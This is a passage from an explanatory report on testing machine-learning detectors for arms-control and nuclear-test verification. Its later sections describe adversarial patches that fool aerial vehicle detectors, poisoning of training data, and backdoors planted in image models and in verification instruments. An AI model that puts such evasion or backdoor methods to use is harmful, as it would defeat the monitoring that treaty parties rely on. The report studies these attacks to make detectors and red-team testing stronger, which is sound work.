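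Overlap between training and test sets doesn't always change the score much. *Measuring Duplication, Leakage, and Rendering Dependence in Malware-as-Image Benchmarks* (2026) covers models that recognise malicious software from pictures of its code. On three published test sets, accuracy differed by about 16, 22 and 2 points between images with a near-copy in the training set and images without one. In *MMATR-X* (2026), which covers satellite and radar images, removing 160 overlapping images from a test set lowered the score by only 0.1 points. A developer can compare scores with and without the overlapping images in an afternoon, and should report both.

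Pre-trained models are harder to check, because the developer may not have their original training data. *Data Leakage in Visual Datasets* (2025) cites overlap of up to 21.5 per cent between the training data of CLIP, a widely used image model, and standard test sets. Pictures of the best-known nuclear sites are common on the internet, so they make a poor test for a pre-trained model, which may have already seen them in training.

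### Shared backgrounds and random splits

Training and test images can also share a background. MSTAR, the standard dataset for recognising military vehicles by radar, dates from the late 1990s. *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (2026) reviews the evidence that models use the ground around the vehicles to identify them. One network trained on the ground alone named the vehicle correctly over 40 per cent of the time, compared with about 10 per cent for guessing among the usual ten types. Another classifier's accuracy fell from 98 to 33 per cent when the ground was removed, and to 27 per cent when the vehicle was masked instead. *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR* (2023) attributes this to how the data were collected, which linked the texture and brightness of the ground to the type of vehicle.

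A detector for covert buildings could fail in the same way if most of its positive examples were in deserts. A tester can check for this by erasing the buildings from the test images and seeing whether the alarms stop.

Splitting the data randomly into training and test sets hides this problem, as it does with quarry blasts. Holding out whole sites, regions or periods reveals it and also gives the correct number of trials. A developer with 4,000 images of eight covert sites has only eight trials of whether the detector works at a new site. Even if the detector succeeds in all eight, its miss rate could still be as high as 31 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence.

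*Testing a Paired Neural Network to Characterize Aftershock Sequences* (Emry, Donohoe and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from nuclear-test monitoring. Large earthquakes set off so many aftershocks that analysts struggle to keep up. Sandia researchers had trained a network to recognise recordings of similar events, so that software could label the aftershocks quickly. The network must not label an explosion as an aftershock, because analysts could then pay less attention to the explosion.

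The training data came from 15,764 earthquakes around the world, with added noise. On a random 15 per cent of these constructed data, the network did better than the standard method at low false-alarm rates. The team then tried six versions on real aftershocks of the 2015 earthquakes in Chile and Nepal. At one threshold, a version described by Emry and colleagues recognised about half of the matching pairs and wrongly matched about 30 per cent of the non-matching pairs.

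Part of that drop may come from the second test itself. Emry and colleagues had no reliable record of which aftershocks should match, and they think the makeshift rules they used instead probably lowered the scores. They also ask whether noisy copies of the same recording differed enough to be very useful for training.

Other models have lost less accuracy when moved to everyday data. *Exploration of Machine Learning Methods to Seismic Event Discrimination* (2025) tested classifiers on a curated set of events from the Pacific Northwest, then on a seismic network's routine recordings. Two neural networks were nearly as accurate on the routine recordings, where one still identified 93 per cent of explosions. A model that used hand-designed features did worse on these noisier records, although physics-based features can help when a model is moved to a new region. The study tests the effect of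 data quality more than the effect of a new region.

### Easy cases and repeated tests

An evaluation can also be too easy. De Troullioud de Lanversin and colleagues found that nuclear tests with yields far above or below a limit are simple to classify and inflate the score, so for their main results they used only yields within a factor of ten of each limit.

Easy harmless cases cause a similar problem. Suppose a hypothetical test set contains 10,000 harmless image tiles, 9,500 of empty desert and 500 of factories, and the detector raises 50 false alarms, all on factories. Its overall false-alarm rate is 0.5 per cent, but its rate for factories is 10 per cent. An inspecting party using the detector in an industrial region would have to raise the threshold to keep up with the alarms, and the detector would then miss more violations than it did in the test. Results should therefore give a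 separate rate for each kind of terrain and building.

The last fault comes from using the same test data repeatedly. If a developer sets the threshold just below the lowest score among six real violations, the detector will catch all six, however poor the model is. Trying many models on the same six violations is worse. Suppose a developer tests 20 models, each with a true miss rate of 40 per cent and independent errors, and keeps the best. The chance that at least one catches all six is 62 per cent. Real models share many errors, so the true chance would be lower, but the 39 per cent bound no longer holds for a model chosen this way.

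Anderson and colleagues warn that scarce data often lead developers in nonproliferation work to re-evaluate models on the same examples, which inflates the expected performance. They don't measure by how much. The remedy is to finalize the model and the threshold using other data, then evaluate on the test set only once.

### Calibration and conformal prediction

Some checks, such as calibration, can continue after the inspecting party starts using the detector. A detector is calibrated if its scores match observed frequencies, so that about 20 per cent of the images it scores at 0.2 show a violation. Testers often summarise the mismatch as the expected calibration error, the average gap between the detector's confidence and its accuracy.

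A single calibration figure can hide important differences. Anderson and colleagues compared three ways of estimating the uncertainty of a language model that sorts scientific abstracts by discipline. All three had a calibration error of about 0.13, but the share of abstracts whose true discipline appeared in the set of plausible answers ranged from 70 to 83 per cent.

Calibration is also a poor measure of misses when violations are rare. If one image in 10,000 shows a violation, a detector that gives every image a score of 0.0001 is perfectly calibrated but cannot distinguish violations from other images. The scores are still worth monitoring in use, because a sudden change in their distribution may mean that the data have changed. Detecting this change doesn't require knowing which images show violations.

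Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed from the late 1990s, turns a detector's scores into a guarantee about its error rate. The developer holds out n known violations from training and sets the threshold at the lowest of their scores. If the next violation is like the others, each of the n + 1 violations is equally likely to have the lowest score, so the chance of missing the new one is at most 1/(n + 1).

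With six violations, this guarantees an average miss rate of no more than 14 per cent. Guaranteeing 1 per cent takes 99 violations. These figures look better than the earlier bounds only because they are averaged over all the sets of violations the developer might have drawn. The miss rate with a particular set may be higher. The 95 per cent bound on it is still 3 per cent with 99 violations and 39 per cent with six. The threshold may also be so low that the detector raises far too many false alarms.

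The guarantee assumes that old and new violations are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them together would make no statistical difference. This assumption fails if a state changes its methods, if the detector is used in another region, or if the known violations were easier to find than the rest, and at least one of these is likely in verification.

The method works better for false alarms than for misses. An inspecting party can take 10,000 harmless images from last month and set the threshold so that 1 per cent of them raise an alarm. Next month's false alarm rate should be similar unless something changes how the images look, such as snow.

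### Unfamiliar inputs and abstention

A detector produces a score even for an image unlike anything in its training data. A separate check can catch some of these images. The developer takes a set of ordinary images and uses the model's embeddings to measure the distance from each one to its nearest neighbour in the training set. The check then flags any new image whose distance is greater than 99 per cent of those measured. Among 10,000 ordinary images a month, this would flag about 100, and many more after a move to new terrain.

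This is a form of anomaly detection and has the same weaknesses. An unfamiliar scene can also have an embedding close to that of a familiar one, so an image that passes the check may still be unlike the model's training data.

The detector can then abstain, passing the case to a person or requesting another image instead of returning a score. Leaving abstentions out of the results can make a detector look much better than it is. Suppose that out of 100 violations it flags 80, misses 5 and abstains on 15. Its detection probability is 94 per cent if the abstentions are left out and 80 per cent if they count as misses. The regime's actual figure depends on how many of the 15 the reviewers catch. A tester should report both figures. The tester should also report how often the detector abstains on harmless cases, because each abstention takes up a reviewer's time, much as a false alarm does.

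### Seeded trials

In a seeded trial of a detector, testers insert known examples into the real flow of data and count how many the detector flags. The simplest method is to paste synthetic buildings into fresh satellite images, but this has the same limits as simulated data. A better method is to stage a real event. With a facility operator's help, inspectors could move an empty cask along an undeclared route in front of the cameras, at times that the software's developer doesn't know.

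A staged event tests the whole detection chain, including the effects of bad lighting, lost frames and objects that the first model fails to recognise. Twenty-nine staged movements without a miss would show, with 95 per cent confidence, a miss rate of at most 10 per cent, but only for movements of that kind at that plant. Running the trials at several plants and along several routes makes the result apply more widely.

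Natural features occasionally serve as the known examples. *Results of 2022 and 2023 OSI Field Tests for Seismic Techniques* (Koivisto, 2025) describes a trial in which the test-ban organisation used its seismic methods above a cave system in the Austrian Alps, on voids 5 to 15 metres across at depths of 40 to 350 metres. Inspectors would also look for an underground cavity after a suspected nuclear test, but a trial like this one doesn't require an explosion.

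### Full field exercises

The largest tests of this kind are the CTBTO's Integrated Field Exercises, which rehearse an on-site inspection after a suspected nuclear explosion. The organisation held the first two in Kazakhstan in 2008 and Jordan in 2014. The third was scheduled to run in Namibia from 10 October to 20 November 2026 (CTBTO, 2025). *Experts gather in Namibia for nuclear test verification exercise* (Africanews, 2026) reported on 5 November that the exercise was under way, with 250 experts taking part.

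The exercise resembles a very large seeded trial. Hartman (2026), in *N$150m nuclear field exercise kicks off in Erongo*, reports that inspection teams are searching about 900 square kilometres for sites the organisers planted. Xinhua's *Namibia hosts first African nuclear test verification exercise* (2026) adds that external evaluators are present and the organisation shipped in about 150 tonnes of equipment.

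No machine-learning tool appears in the plan for the exercise or in these press reports. The plan, set out in Summers and Bramnik's *On-Site Inspection Integrated Field Exercise in 2026 (IFE26)*, lists 17 inspection activities and techniques, from aerial photography to ground-penetrating radar and drilling. Häfner (2025) presented a suitable machine-learning tool at the organisation's science conference, an image-recognition method for finding tiny aftershocks of an underground explosion when training data are scarce. The aftershocks would help inspectors to locate the test site to within a few hundred metres.

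Even if inspectors had used such a tool, the exercise could not have measured its miss rate precisely. If the organisers planted five sites and a detector found all five, the upper bound on its miss rate would still be 45 per cent. The sites may also be easier to find than real ones. The planners choose them to let inspectors practise many techniques, and they also prepare interventions to speed up or redirect the search. A conference paper on *the gap between On-Site Inspection and Integrated Field Exercise* (2025) describes some artificiality as unavoidable.

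Exercises are more useful for finding faults in how the parts work together. A detector that works well in a laboratory may fail in the field because data arrive late, a sensor is badly placed or the inspectors have no time to read its output. The organisers could also save the raw recordings with the locations of the planted sites. Developers could then test detectors on them for years at little extra cost, as long as some of the recordings stayed sealed.

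### Retesting after a change

A test result applies to one combination of model, threshold, sensor and type of site. Medicine has the clearest evidence of what can happen when one of these changes. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) reports that models trained on images from particular MRI scanners lose accuracy on images from other machines, and that systems for diagnosing pneumonia or retinal disease do badly at other hospitals or with other devices. The loss may be quite different for satellites and surveillance cameras, but the cause, distribution shift, is the same.

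When a sensor changes, the inspecting party can run the old and new ones side by side. CTBTO's *Enhancing On-site Inspection Capabilities* describes a field test in which engineers laid seismic-sensing fibre-optic cable alongside conventional sensors on two 400-metre lines. For cameras, a few months of overlap would show whether the detector gives the same scene the same score from both cameras. The inspecting party should stage events during the overlap, because ordinary scenes can't show whether violations score lower with the new camera.

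When a developer updates the model, testers should run the new version on every archived violation, because it may miss one that the old version caught even if its average score is higher. If both versions catch the same six violations, that is still six trials, not twelve. Each retest also gives the developer more information about the test set. Sealing some violations prevents this, but catching both of two sealed violations would still leave a miss rate of up to 78 per cent. With so few examples, limiting the number of retests and recording each one is probably more practical.

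A new site needs its own measurement of false alarms during ordinary activity and, if the operator agrees, a few staged events. Until then, the inspecting party should treat the detector's miss rate at that site as unknown.

### What a test report should contain

An inspecting party that receives a detector from someone else needs enough detail to recalculate the main figures. An adequate report gives:

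- the version of the model, the threshold, the sensor and the definition of a violation, with the date on which the developer fixed each of them;
- the number of real violations in the test, the number of separate sites or events they came from, and the misses, with the 95 per cent bound;
- the same figures for staged and simulated violations, without adding them to the real ones;
- false alarms per month, for each type of terrain or facility;
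- the sites, regions and periods that the developer held out, and the results of the searches for near-copies and background effects;
- how many models and thresholds anyone tried on the test data;
- abstentions, both left out and counted as misses;
- the conditions with the highest miss rate, including any that the testers could not try;
- the changes that would require a new test.

For the seismic detector that caught all of North Korea's tests, the second entry would read "six events at one site, no misses; miss rate at most 39 per cent if the events are independent, and up to 95 per cent if they are not".

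## Testing against a state that adapts

A state that cheats picks its own method, so a detector with a high average detection probability can still have a serious weakness. Suppose that in a test, a detector flags 88 of 90 missile launchers parked in the open but only two of ten parked under cover. Its average detection probability is 90 per cent, but this falls to 20 per cent if a state always parks its launchers under cover.

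Hiding a launcher limits its use, since crews can't train with one that never leaves its shelter. The relevant measure of reliability is the lowest detection probability a state can achieve with sacrifices it would accept. Estimating this requires a different kind of test, in which someone with time and money tries to evade the detector.

### How states adapt

| Adaptation | How it causes an error |
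|---|---|
| Hiding | No sensor records the signature |
| Timing | The signature appears only between observations |
| Decoys | False objects inflate a count or stand in for missing ones |
| Imitating permitted work | The sensor records the activity, but it looks lawful |
| Misleading surface patterns | A person can see the object, but the model gives it a low score |
| Falsified or poisoned data | The record or the training data is wrong before the model scores anything |

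Hiding, timing, decoys and imitation are much older than machine learning. In late 1995 American satellites photographed preparations for a nuclear test at India's Pokhran site. The American ambassador showed Indian officials the evidence and urged them to stop, and India held back. Before its tests of May 1998, crews did much of the work at night and allowed for satellite passes, and the United States learned of the tests from India's own announcement. An inspecting party usually has to show some evidence to make an accusation convincing, but the other side can then learn what gave it away.

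Decoys have worked well in war. Air crews in the 1991 Gulf War reported destroying about 80 of Iraq's mobile missile launchers. The US Air Force's post-war survey could not confirm any of these reports, and judged that most of the targets were decoys or ordinary vehicles such as tanker trucks. In 2022 Ukrainian officials told the Washington Post that wooden copies of American rocket launchers had drawn at least ten Russian cruise missiles. Pilots and drone operators have less time than treaty analysts, so these cases don't give a miss rate for verification, but they suggest that a copy that looks real on camera can cost far less than the real thing.

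Imitation can succeed even when the sensor works perfectly. In 1983 American satellites found a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty banned early-warning radars that far inland, but the Soviet Union claimed that this one would track spacecraft, which the treaty allowed. The Soviet government didn't admit the violation until 1989.

Treaties have tried to outlaw concealment, but with some gaps. The ABM Treaty banned deliberate concealment from the other side's satellites (Krepon 2010, *National Blindness & National Technical Means*), but the same article exempted existing construction and overhaul practices. The SALT I agreement repeated the article. In the 1970s, Soviet officials complained about shelters that the United States had placed over missile silos while working on them. Washington said the shelters kept out the weather,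 and eventually cut their size by about half. A detector that relied on a view of the open silo would have failed whether the shelters were meant to keep out the weather or to hide the work.

China never accepted such a ban. A Foreign Policy article, which the Bulgarian news site Actualno relays in *Отвъд бойните глави*, describes Chinese mobile launchers disguised as civilian trucks and missiles kept in tunnels. According to the article, the United States and Russia are likely to be freer to adopt similar methods now that New START has expired.

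### Patterns that mislead a vision model

In 2023, satellite images showed Russian bombers with car tyres laid across their wings. Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said in 2024 that tyres can make an aircraft hard for computer vision models to recognise. Public accounts give no figures for the effect.

Researchers have measured the effect of a more refined version, the adversarial patch, a coloured pattern that an attacker repeatedly adjusts using a copy of the model to cause as many errors as possible. In a digital test, software pastes the pattern into an existing image. In a physical test, someone prints it, puts it on or near a real object and photographs the scene from above. The two kinds of test have given very different results.

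Digital patches can sharply reduce a detector's accuracy. Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models*, attacked several versions of a common vehicle detector. On one set of aerial images, a small patch cut mean average precision from 45 to 19, and a larger one cut it to zero. A larger patch of random colours lowered it only to 27, so the fall came partly from hiding some of the picture and partly from the adversarial design.

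A detector can get a low precision score because of false detections, even if it still finds most of the vehicles. For a version trained on drone images of a desert, the patch lowered the score from 71 to 2, but average recall, which measures how many of the real vehicles the detector found, fell only from 77 to 73. The patch had mostly triggered false detections, which an inspected state could use to overload reviewers but not to hide a vehicle.

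In 22 drone videos, the team could not find one frame in which a printed patch worked as intended, although close-up photographs of the same prints did confuse the models. For the videos, they fixed a patch about 1.2 metres square to the roof of a Jeep and filmed it on a desert property in California, mostly from about 120 metres up. Size is the likely reason the patches failed, since shrinking a patch by about a tenth removed its effect in one digital example. Hartnett and colleagues conclude that such patches are not a serious threat to overhead detectors with current models and methods. They also say that they had a small computing budget, did not explore conditions systematically, and judged some results by eye.

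Others have had more success. *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector* (2021) calls such attacks a realistic threat, although their effect depended on light, weather, season and distance. Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, report both digital and physical tests of the same detector. Digital patches reduced its mean average precision from 56 to between 4 and 11, depending on the patch's position and training. Random patterns in the same positions reduced it to between 20 and 40.

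For the physical test, they report results for printed patches on and around three cars, filmed from 40 and 60 metres. The detector's confidence that it was looking at a vehicle fell to between 20 and 75 per cent of its normal level. Patterns laid around the car had weakened this confidence most in the digital test, but patterns on the roof generally worked better in reality. A developer who had tested only digitally would have prepared for the wrong attack. (Woo and Lee credit their table of physical results to an earlier work, so the 2021 study and theirs may not be independent evidence.)

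A drop in confidence causes a miss only if the score falls below the detection threshold. A car that normally scores 0.9 would score 0.18 at the stronger end of that range and about 0.68 at the weaker end. With a threshold of 0.5, the detector would miss the car at the lower score and flag it at the higher one.

None of these physical tests used a satellite. At the 30-centimetre resolution of the sharpest commercial images, a roof patch the size Woo and Lee describe would cover around 11 pixels, far too few to reproduce a pattern designed with 32,000 pixels. A bomber or a factory roof has room for a much larger patch. *CBA* (2023), which also develops an attack on aerial detectors, notes that physical studies are scarce compared with digital ones. For verification, tests on real buildings or aircraft seen from orbit would be more useful than another test on cars.

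### Falsified and poisoned data

A state can also falsify the data that a detector receives while it is in use. In 2021 Bjorn Bergman, an analyst of ship movements, identified false position broadcasts for nearly 100 warships. Satellite images helped expose the false broadcasts by showing empty sea where a ship was supposed to be.

Withholding data can have a similar effect. In August 2019, an explosion at a Russian missile test site released radiation, and several Russian stations in the test-ban network then stopped sending data. Operators at two of them reported communication problems. The timing made people suspicious, but a detector that skips missing records would have raised no alarm. A gap in data from the inspected state should therefore count as an event to examine.

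Poisoned training data change what a model learns. The crudest method is to slip a violation into the records of ordinary activity used to train an anomaly detector. A more careful attacker can plant a backdoor, which makes the model fail only when a particular mark is present. Tianyu Gu and colleagues demonstrated this with traffic signs in 2017. Their model was about as accurate as a clean one on ordinary signs, but it misread more than 90 per cent of stop signs with a small added mark as speed-limit signs. An ordinary test set would not reveal the backdoor because none of its images contain the mark.

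Pre-trained models give a state more opportunity to tamper with training data, since that data comes largely from the internet. In 2023 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues calculated that someone could have replaced about 40,000 images, or 0.01 per cent, of a popular collection of 400 million for 60 dollars by buying expired web addresses. A backdoor planted this way might not work in a satellite detector, especially if the developer trains the model further on trusted images, but a developer who doesn't know where the training data came from can't rule out a working one.

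### Counting missiles without inspectors

*Inspections without Inspectors* (Morić and Korda, 2025), published three months before New START expired, is the most detailed proposal for relying on satellites. The treaty had allowed up to 18 inspections a year at each side's sites. Morić and Korda's interim agreement would keep the treaty's limits, including 1,550 deployed warheads, but replace on-site inspections with what they call "cooperative technical means", in which each state would deliberately make its weapons visible to the other's satellites.

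Counting silos is the easiest part. A silo for an American Minuteman missile is about 24 metres deep, and digging one produces some 1,100 cubic metres of earth. In 2021, non-governmental analysts found hundreds of new silos in northern China within two months. Submarines are also large and can use only a few ports.

Algorithms would be used mainly at air bases. Radar satellites would photograph a base in any weather, and a model would count the aircraft, sort them by type and mark those that had moved. Once the sky cleared, an optical satellite would read a code painted on each bomber. Morić and Korda illustrate the radar step with 2020 images of Russia's Dyagilevo air base, but their text gives no error rates for the algorithm. A decoy or a disguised bomber could change the count, so the agreement would need error rates for these as well as for ordinary aircraft.

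Mobile launchers would also carry codes or simpler markings. When inspectors announced a visit under New START, the host had an hour before it had to lock down the base, which often gave Russia enough time to drive its launchers out. Satellites can observe a base without notice, but painted codes are easy to copy. For a reliable count, the host would have to expose all its launchers at about the same time, so that it could not use one code for two vehicles.

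Satellite images also have to show whether a silo contains a missile. The inspecting party would choose a silo and a time, and the host would open the door. Current commercial images may not be sharp enough. In one image with 30-centimetre resolution, five bumps in a submarine's open tubes could be either missile canisters or water seals. American military satellites can reach a resolution of about 10 centimetres. Morić and Korda think this could be enough in good conditions, unless the host uses an inflatable or a cover to make a silo look loaded or empty.

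They suggest that hosts could paint the missile's shroud in a distinctive colour, light the inside of the silo, or place radar reflectors in empty silos. These measures mainly help an honest state prove its case. A state that builds a decoy can paint it the same colour, and can put a reflector on top of a cover. Letting the inspecting party choose the silo is a better protection, because the host would need decoys ready in every silo.

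Suppose a state has 400 silos and secretly keeps missiles in 20 that it has declared empty or never intended to show. If the other side picks 18 silos at random each year, it has a 61 per cent chance of picking at least one of the 20. If a cover fools the analysts half the time, the chance of exposing the violation falls to 37 per cent. Morić and Korda argue that remote checks could be more frequent than inspections because they disturb a base less. Raising the number of checks to 60 a year would increase the chance to 79 per cent, even with the covers.

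Warheads are harder to count. The host would uncover the front of a missile so that satellites could count the re-entry vehicles, the cones that carry warheads back through the atmosphere. Satellites could not detect whether a cone contained a nuclear warhead or a dummy, so the count would give only an upper limit on the number of nuclear warheads on that missile.

### A 12-hour loading operation

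A state that can't disguise a loaded silo might try to load one unseen. A Sandia study from 2000 estimated that loading a Russian SS-18 missile takes about 12 hours. The work requires cranes and support vehicles, which are visible in commercial satellite images. Morić and Korda say that because orbits are predictable, the inspecting party needs images at intervals shorter than the loading time.

Whether that is enough depends on the chance of success at each pass. Take an invented case in which a satellite passes every four hours, 60 per cent of passes give a usable image, and the detector raises an alarm on 90 per cent of usable images that show loading. The chance per pass is 0.6 × 0.9, or 54 per cent. With three independent passes, the detection probability is

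1 − 0.46³ = 90 per cent

If the state hides or interrupts the work so that only one pass can reveal it, the probability falls to 54 per cent, even though the satellites, the model and the accuracy that the developer would report are unchanged.

Even the 90 per cent is optimistic, because cloud often lasts all day. If the sky is either clear for all three passes or cloudy for all three, the detection probability is just under 60 per cent even when the state makes no effort to hide, and a state that waits for a cloudy forecast can lower it further. But hiding is rarely perfect. If each of the two passes the state hides from still has a 10 per cent chance of triggering an alarm, detection rises from 54 to 63 per cent.

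A state that loads ten silos and exposes each loading to one satellite pass would avoid every alarm with a probability of only 0.46¹⁰, or about one in 2,400. This supports Morić and Korda's claim that satellites would reveal a large build-up more reliably than a small one. But the calculation assumes that the chance of detecting each loading is independent of the others, and a cover that hides the loading crane once may well hide it all ten times.

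Morić and Korda address the problem of timing mainly through prior notification. Each side would tell the other before loading a missile, so any loading without notice would itself be a violation. A state could still describe loading as maintenance, but they expect that if it did so unusually often, the pattern would show up over time. This again makes large violations easier to detect than small ones. The parties would also promise not to interfere with each other's satellites.

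One proposal for stored warheads is to make any movement leave visible traces. A radar satellite can reveal vehicle tracks on disturbed ground by comparing the signals reflected on two passes. Compacted sand or loose metal chains on access roads would make the tracks clearer, and concrete blocks in front of bunkers would force the host to bring in heavy equipment. These measures give a satellite more time to detect movement, because the traces remain after the lorry has gone.

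### Limits and objections

Morić and Korda acknowledge that satellites would at first be less likely than inspectors' visits to detect violations. The transfer of a few warheads could escape notice because no satellite observes a site continuously. But they expect confidence to grow as each side learns the other's routines.

In January 2025, years after the last New START inspections, an American assessment expressed high confidence that Russia had not undertaken large-scale activity above the treaty's limits. The assessment is weaker evidence that remote monitoring works than it seems, because if Russia complied, the satellites had no large violation to find. Past inspections had also provided years of detailed knowledge, which will go out of date.

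Albertson (2026), in *New START might be dead, but legally binding arms control isn't*, argues for nearly the opposite kind of treaty, one focused on inspections and information sharing instead of numerical limits. His approach would gather evidence that satellites can't, such as radiation readings. But it needs the access that Russia has refused, and Morić and Korda take that refusal as given.

Like inspections, satellite checks can expose weaknesses to an attacker. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) criticises work on verification technology for focusing almost entirely on the benefits of transparency and neglecting the added security risks. Showing a mobile launcher to a satellite reveals its location to the other side, and China in particular relies on concealment to protect its missiles. Morić and Korda answer that observation windows could be short, that a launcher's markings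 could be removed when it leaves on patrol, and that satellites can't see fine technical details. These limits would reduce the risk, but a government that fears a first strike may still prefer to hide its launchers.

### Testing with a red team

A red team plays the evading side in a test. Its task should be something the inspected state would want to do, such as loading a missile without triggering an alarm. Fooling the model on a single image isn't enough, because a later image or another sensor may still expose the activity.

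The test report has to state the team's budget and what it knew about the model. Woo and Lee gave their attacker a complete copy of the model, which they describe as a way to find the upper bound of its vulnerability. Hartnett and colleagues also tried each printed patch against models other than the one they had used to design it. A useful series of tests would first give the team only a public description of the model, then let it submit images and see the scores, and finally give it the full model. If detection collapses only at the last stage, it depends heavily on keeping the model secret. The parties have to negotiate whether the inspected state may see the model, but testers should know in advance how much a leak would weaken detection.

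The team should try simple methods first. Hartnett and colleagues point out that an attack with a printed pattern is contrived if something simpler works as well, such as covering a stop sign with a plastic sheet to defeat a car's cameras. For a silo, the first trials should use ordinary tarpaulins, night work and bad weather. Adversarial patterns are worth testing only where they hide something a tarpaulin can't, or where a tarpaulin would look suspicious.

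Many published tests use a fixed list of attacks. In an adaptive test, a team studies the defence and designs an attack for it, as a state would. In 2020 Florian Tramèr and colleagues examined 13 published defences for image and other models, most of which had seemed to work in their developers' own tests, and circumvented all of them. Those attacks were digital, so they overstate what someone could do with paint and canvas, but they show that surviving known attacks is weak evidence that a detector will withstand one designed for it.

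Digital trials are still a good, inexpensive way to find weaknesses. The team can try thousands of variations on a computer, then build the few most promising ones and photograph them with the real sensor. The report should give the digital and physical results separately, because a combined success rate would depend mostly on how many digital trials the team had run.

Results are most useful when reported as the resources a state would need to evade detection. This table continues the loading example, using figures invented to show the format.

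| Red team | Knowledge of the model | Detection probability | Time to load one missile |
|---|---|---|---|
| No evasion | None | 90% | 12 hours |
| Two people for a week | Public description | 63% | 20 hours |
| Six people for two months | Full copy | 35% | 36 hours |

On these figures, a state using the best evasion would need 15 days instead of five to load ten silos one after another. Whether that delay is acceptable to the state depends on why it wants the missiles. The inspecting party could publish such a table but keep the methods confidential, so that the test does not teach states how to evade detection.

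A red team's failure to evade detection provides limited reassurance. If 20 independent attempts all trigger an alarm, the chance that a similar attempt succeeds could still be as high as 14 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. That calculation does not cover a state with more money or a better idea than the red team had. In biological weapons work, a red team would probably need little effort to imitate a vaccine plant.

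### Which defences help

Using different sensors is the most promising defence against physical deception. Paint that misleads a camera has no particular effect on radar, and a wooden launcher reflects radio waves differently from a steel one. In the loading example, suppose a radar satellite produces a usable image on every pass and the radar detector also recognises 90 per cent of loading operations. A state that leaves a single pass in view then has a 90 per cent chance of being detected, instead of 54 per cent. The assumed recognition rate is doubtful, because radar images are harder to simulate and to train on.

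The German Federal Foreign Office favours combining sensors so that a monitoring network relies on more than one signature. Combining them helps less against methods that defeat several sensors at once. A solid roof blocks cameras and largely blocks radar, and a factory that looks lawful also has heat and traffic that look lawful. A red team should therefore attack the combined system, because testing each sensor separately can't show which methods defeat them all.

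Random timing is effective against states that plan around a schedule. One unexpected pass during the 12 hours, in addition to the one the state has left in view, raises detection from 54 to 79 per cent. Satellites can't easily change their orbits, but an inspecting party can buy images from many companies without announcing which ones. The Federal Foreign Office adds that drones are harder to predict than fixed sensors, which makes violations harder to conceal. However, drones over military territory would need the inspected state's consent.

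Adversarial training adds misleading examples to the training data with the correct labels. In a 2017 experiment on small photographs, Aleksander Mądry and colleagues raised accuracy under a strong digital attack from 3.5 to 45.8 per cent, but accuracy on ordinary images fell from 95.2 to 87.3 per cent. A similar loss could mean far more false alarms for a detector that examines thousands of harmless images a month. The gain also applies mainly to the type of attack in the training data. Adversarial training is therefore hard to justify until a red team has found a physical pattern that fools the detector.

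Updating a detector lets the inspecting party respond to evasion methods it has discovered. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* describes a race between technologies that help states build weapons unnoticed and technologies that detect them, and argues that the pace of innovation on each side will increasingly shape proliferation. A detector that nobody updates would fall behind. But frequent retraining on new data from the inspected state gives that state more chances to poison the model. A safer routine is to keep an unchanged copy of the original model, run both versions on the same images, and have a person look at any site where the old model raises an alarm and the new one doesn't.

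## Agreeing on a model that both sides can check

An inspecting party can test a detector until it is satisfied, but the inspected state has no reason to trust those tests. The inspected state wants to be sure that the detector does not record military secrets and will not report a violation that did not happen, while the inspecting party wants to be sure that nobody has altered the detector to miss a violation. Measures that reassure one side can alarm the other. If inspectors take the detector home to examine it, they could add a hidden recorder, but if the detector stays in the inspected state, that state could tamper with it.

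The conflict is most severe inside weapons sites. A government can run a detector on its own satellite images without anyone's permission, though it may need other governments to accept the detector if it wants them to believe an accusation.

### Certification, authentication and information barriers

The inspected state uses certification to gain confidence that sensitive information will stay secure, and the inspecting party uses authentication to gain confidence that the reported result reflects the true state of the item. Marleau (2015), in *Authentication Issues in Zero Knowledge Protocols*, stresses that both apply to the whole system, not just the hardware. MacArthur, Hauck and Thron (2012), in *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems*, explain that either is relatively straightforward alone. Achieving both is harder because each side wants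 to be the last to examine the instrument in private.

The usual solution is an information barrier. Tolk (2007), in *Authentication and Certification Approaches for Information Barriers*, defines this as technology and procedures that keep classified information from inspectors while assuring them of an accurate result. The instrument may measure a warhead in detail, but it shows only a green or red light. The light might indicate whether the object contains more than an agreed mass of plutonium, or whether it matches a "golden copy", a warhead that both sides already accept as genuine.

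Even a yes-or-no answer reveals some information. If inspectors knew that a component weighed less than 10 kg and could test its mass repeatedly, choosing a new threshold each time, ten answers would give its mass to within about 10 grams. The parties therefore have to fix the threshold and the number of measurements in advance.

A barrier also hides the evidence that inspectors would need to check the result, so they have to trust the electronics. In *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier*, Kowitt, Moore and colleagues (2026) point out that a barrier may contain chips with millions of components about 50 nanometres across, too small for X-rays to resolve. They built a barrier from about 500 ordinary analog parts, each large enough to test or X-ray individually. It counts neutrons in two agreed time windows, and only 15 parts carry the raw signal. In measurements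 on metal plates, it distinguished highly enriched uranium from depleted uranium. Someone could still swap a part during manufacture or shipping, and the researchers have not yet worked out how to authenticate the neutron source, the sensor or the cables.

Almost all of this research is about nuclear weapons. An information barrier needs a question that a measurement can answer, and it is hard to think of one for biological weapons because whether work is banned depends on the intent behind it.

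### What changes when the instrument contains a trained model

MacArthur and colleagues recommend that neither side be able to install a "black box", an element the other side does not fully understand. A neural network arguably breaks this rule even if both sides have a complete copy. A small network with 1,024 inputs and 100 units in its first layer has 102,400 weights in that layer alone. An expert who reads every weight may still not know how the network will treat an unusual input.

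This makes it easier to hide a backdoor. The inspected state might plant one that lets a fake warhead pass when a small block of lead lies beside it. The inspecting party might plant one that turns the light red whenever a warhead has a particular secret feature.

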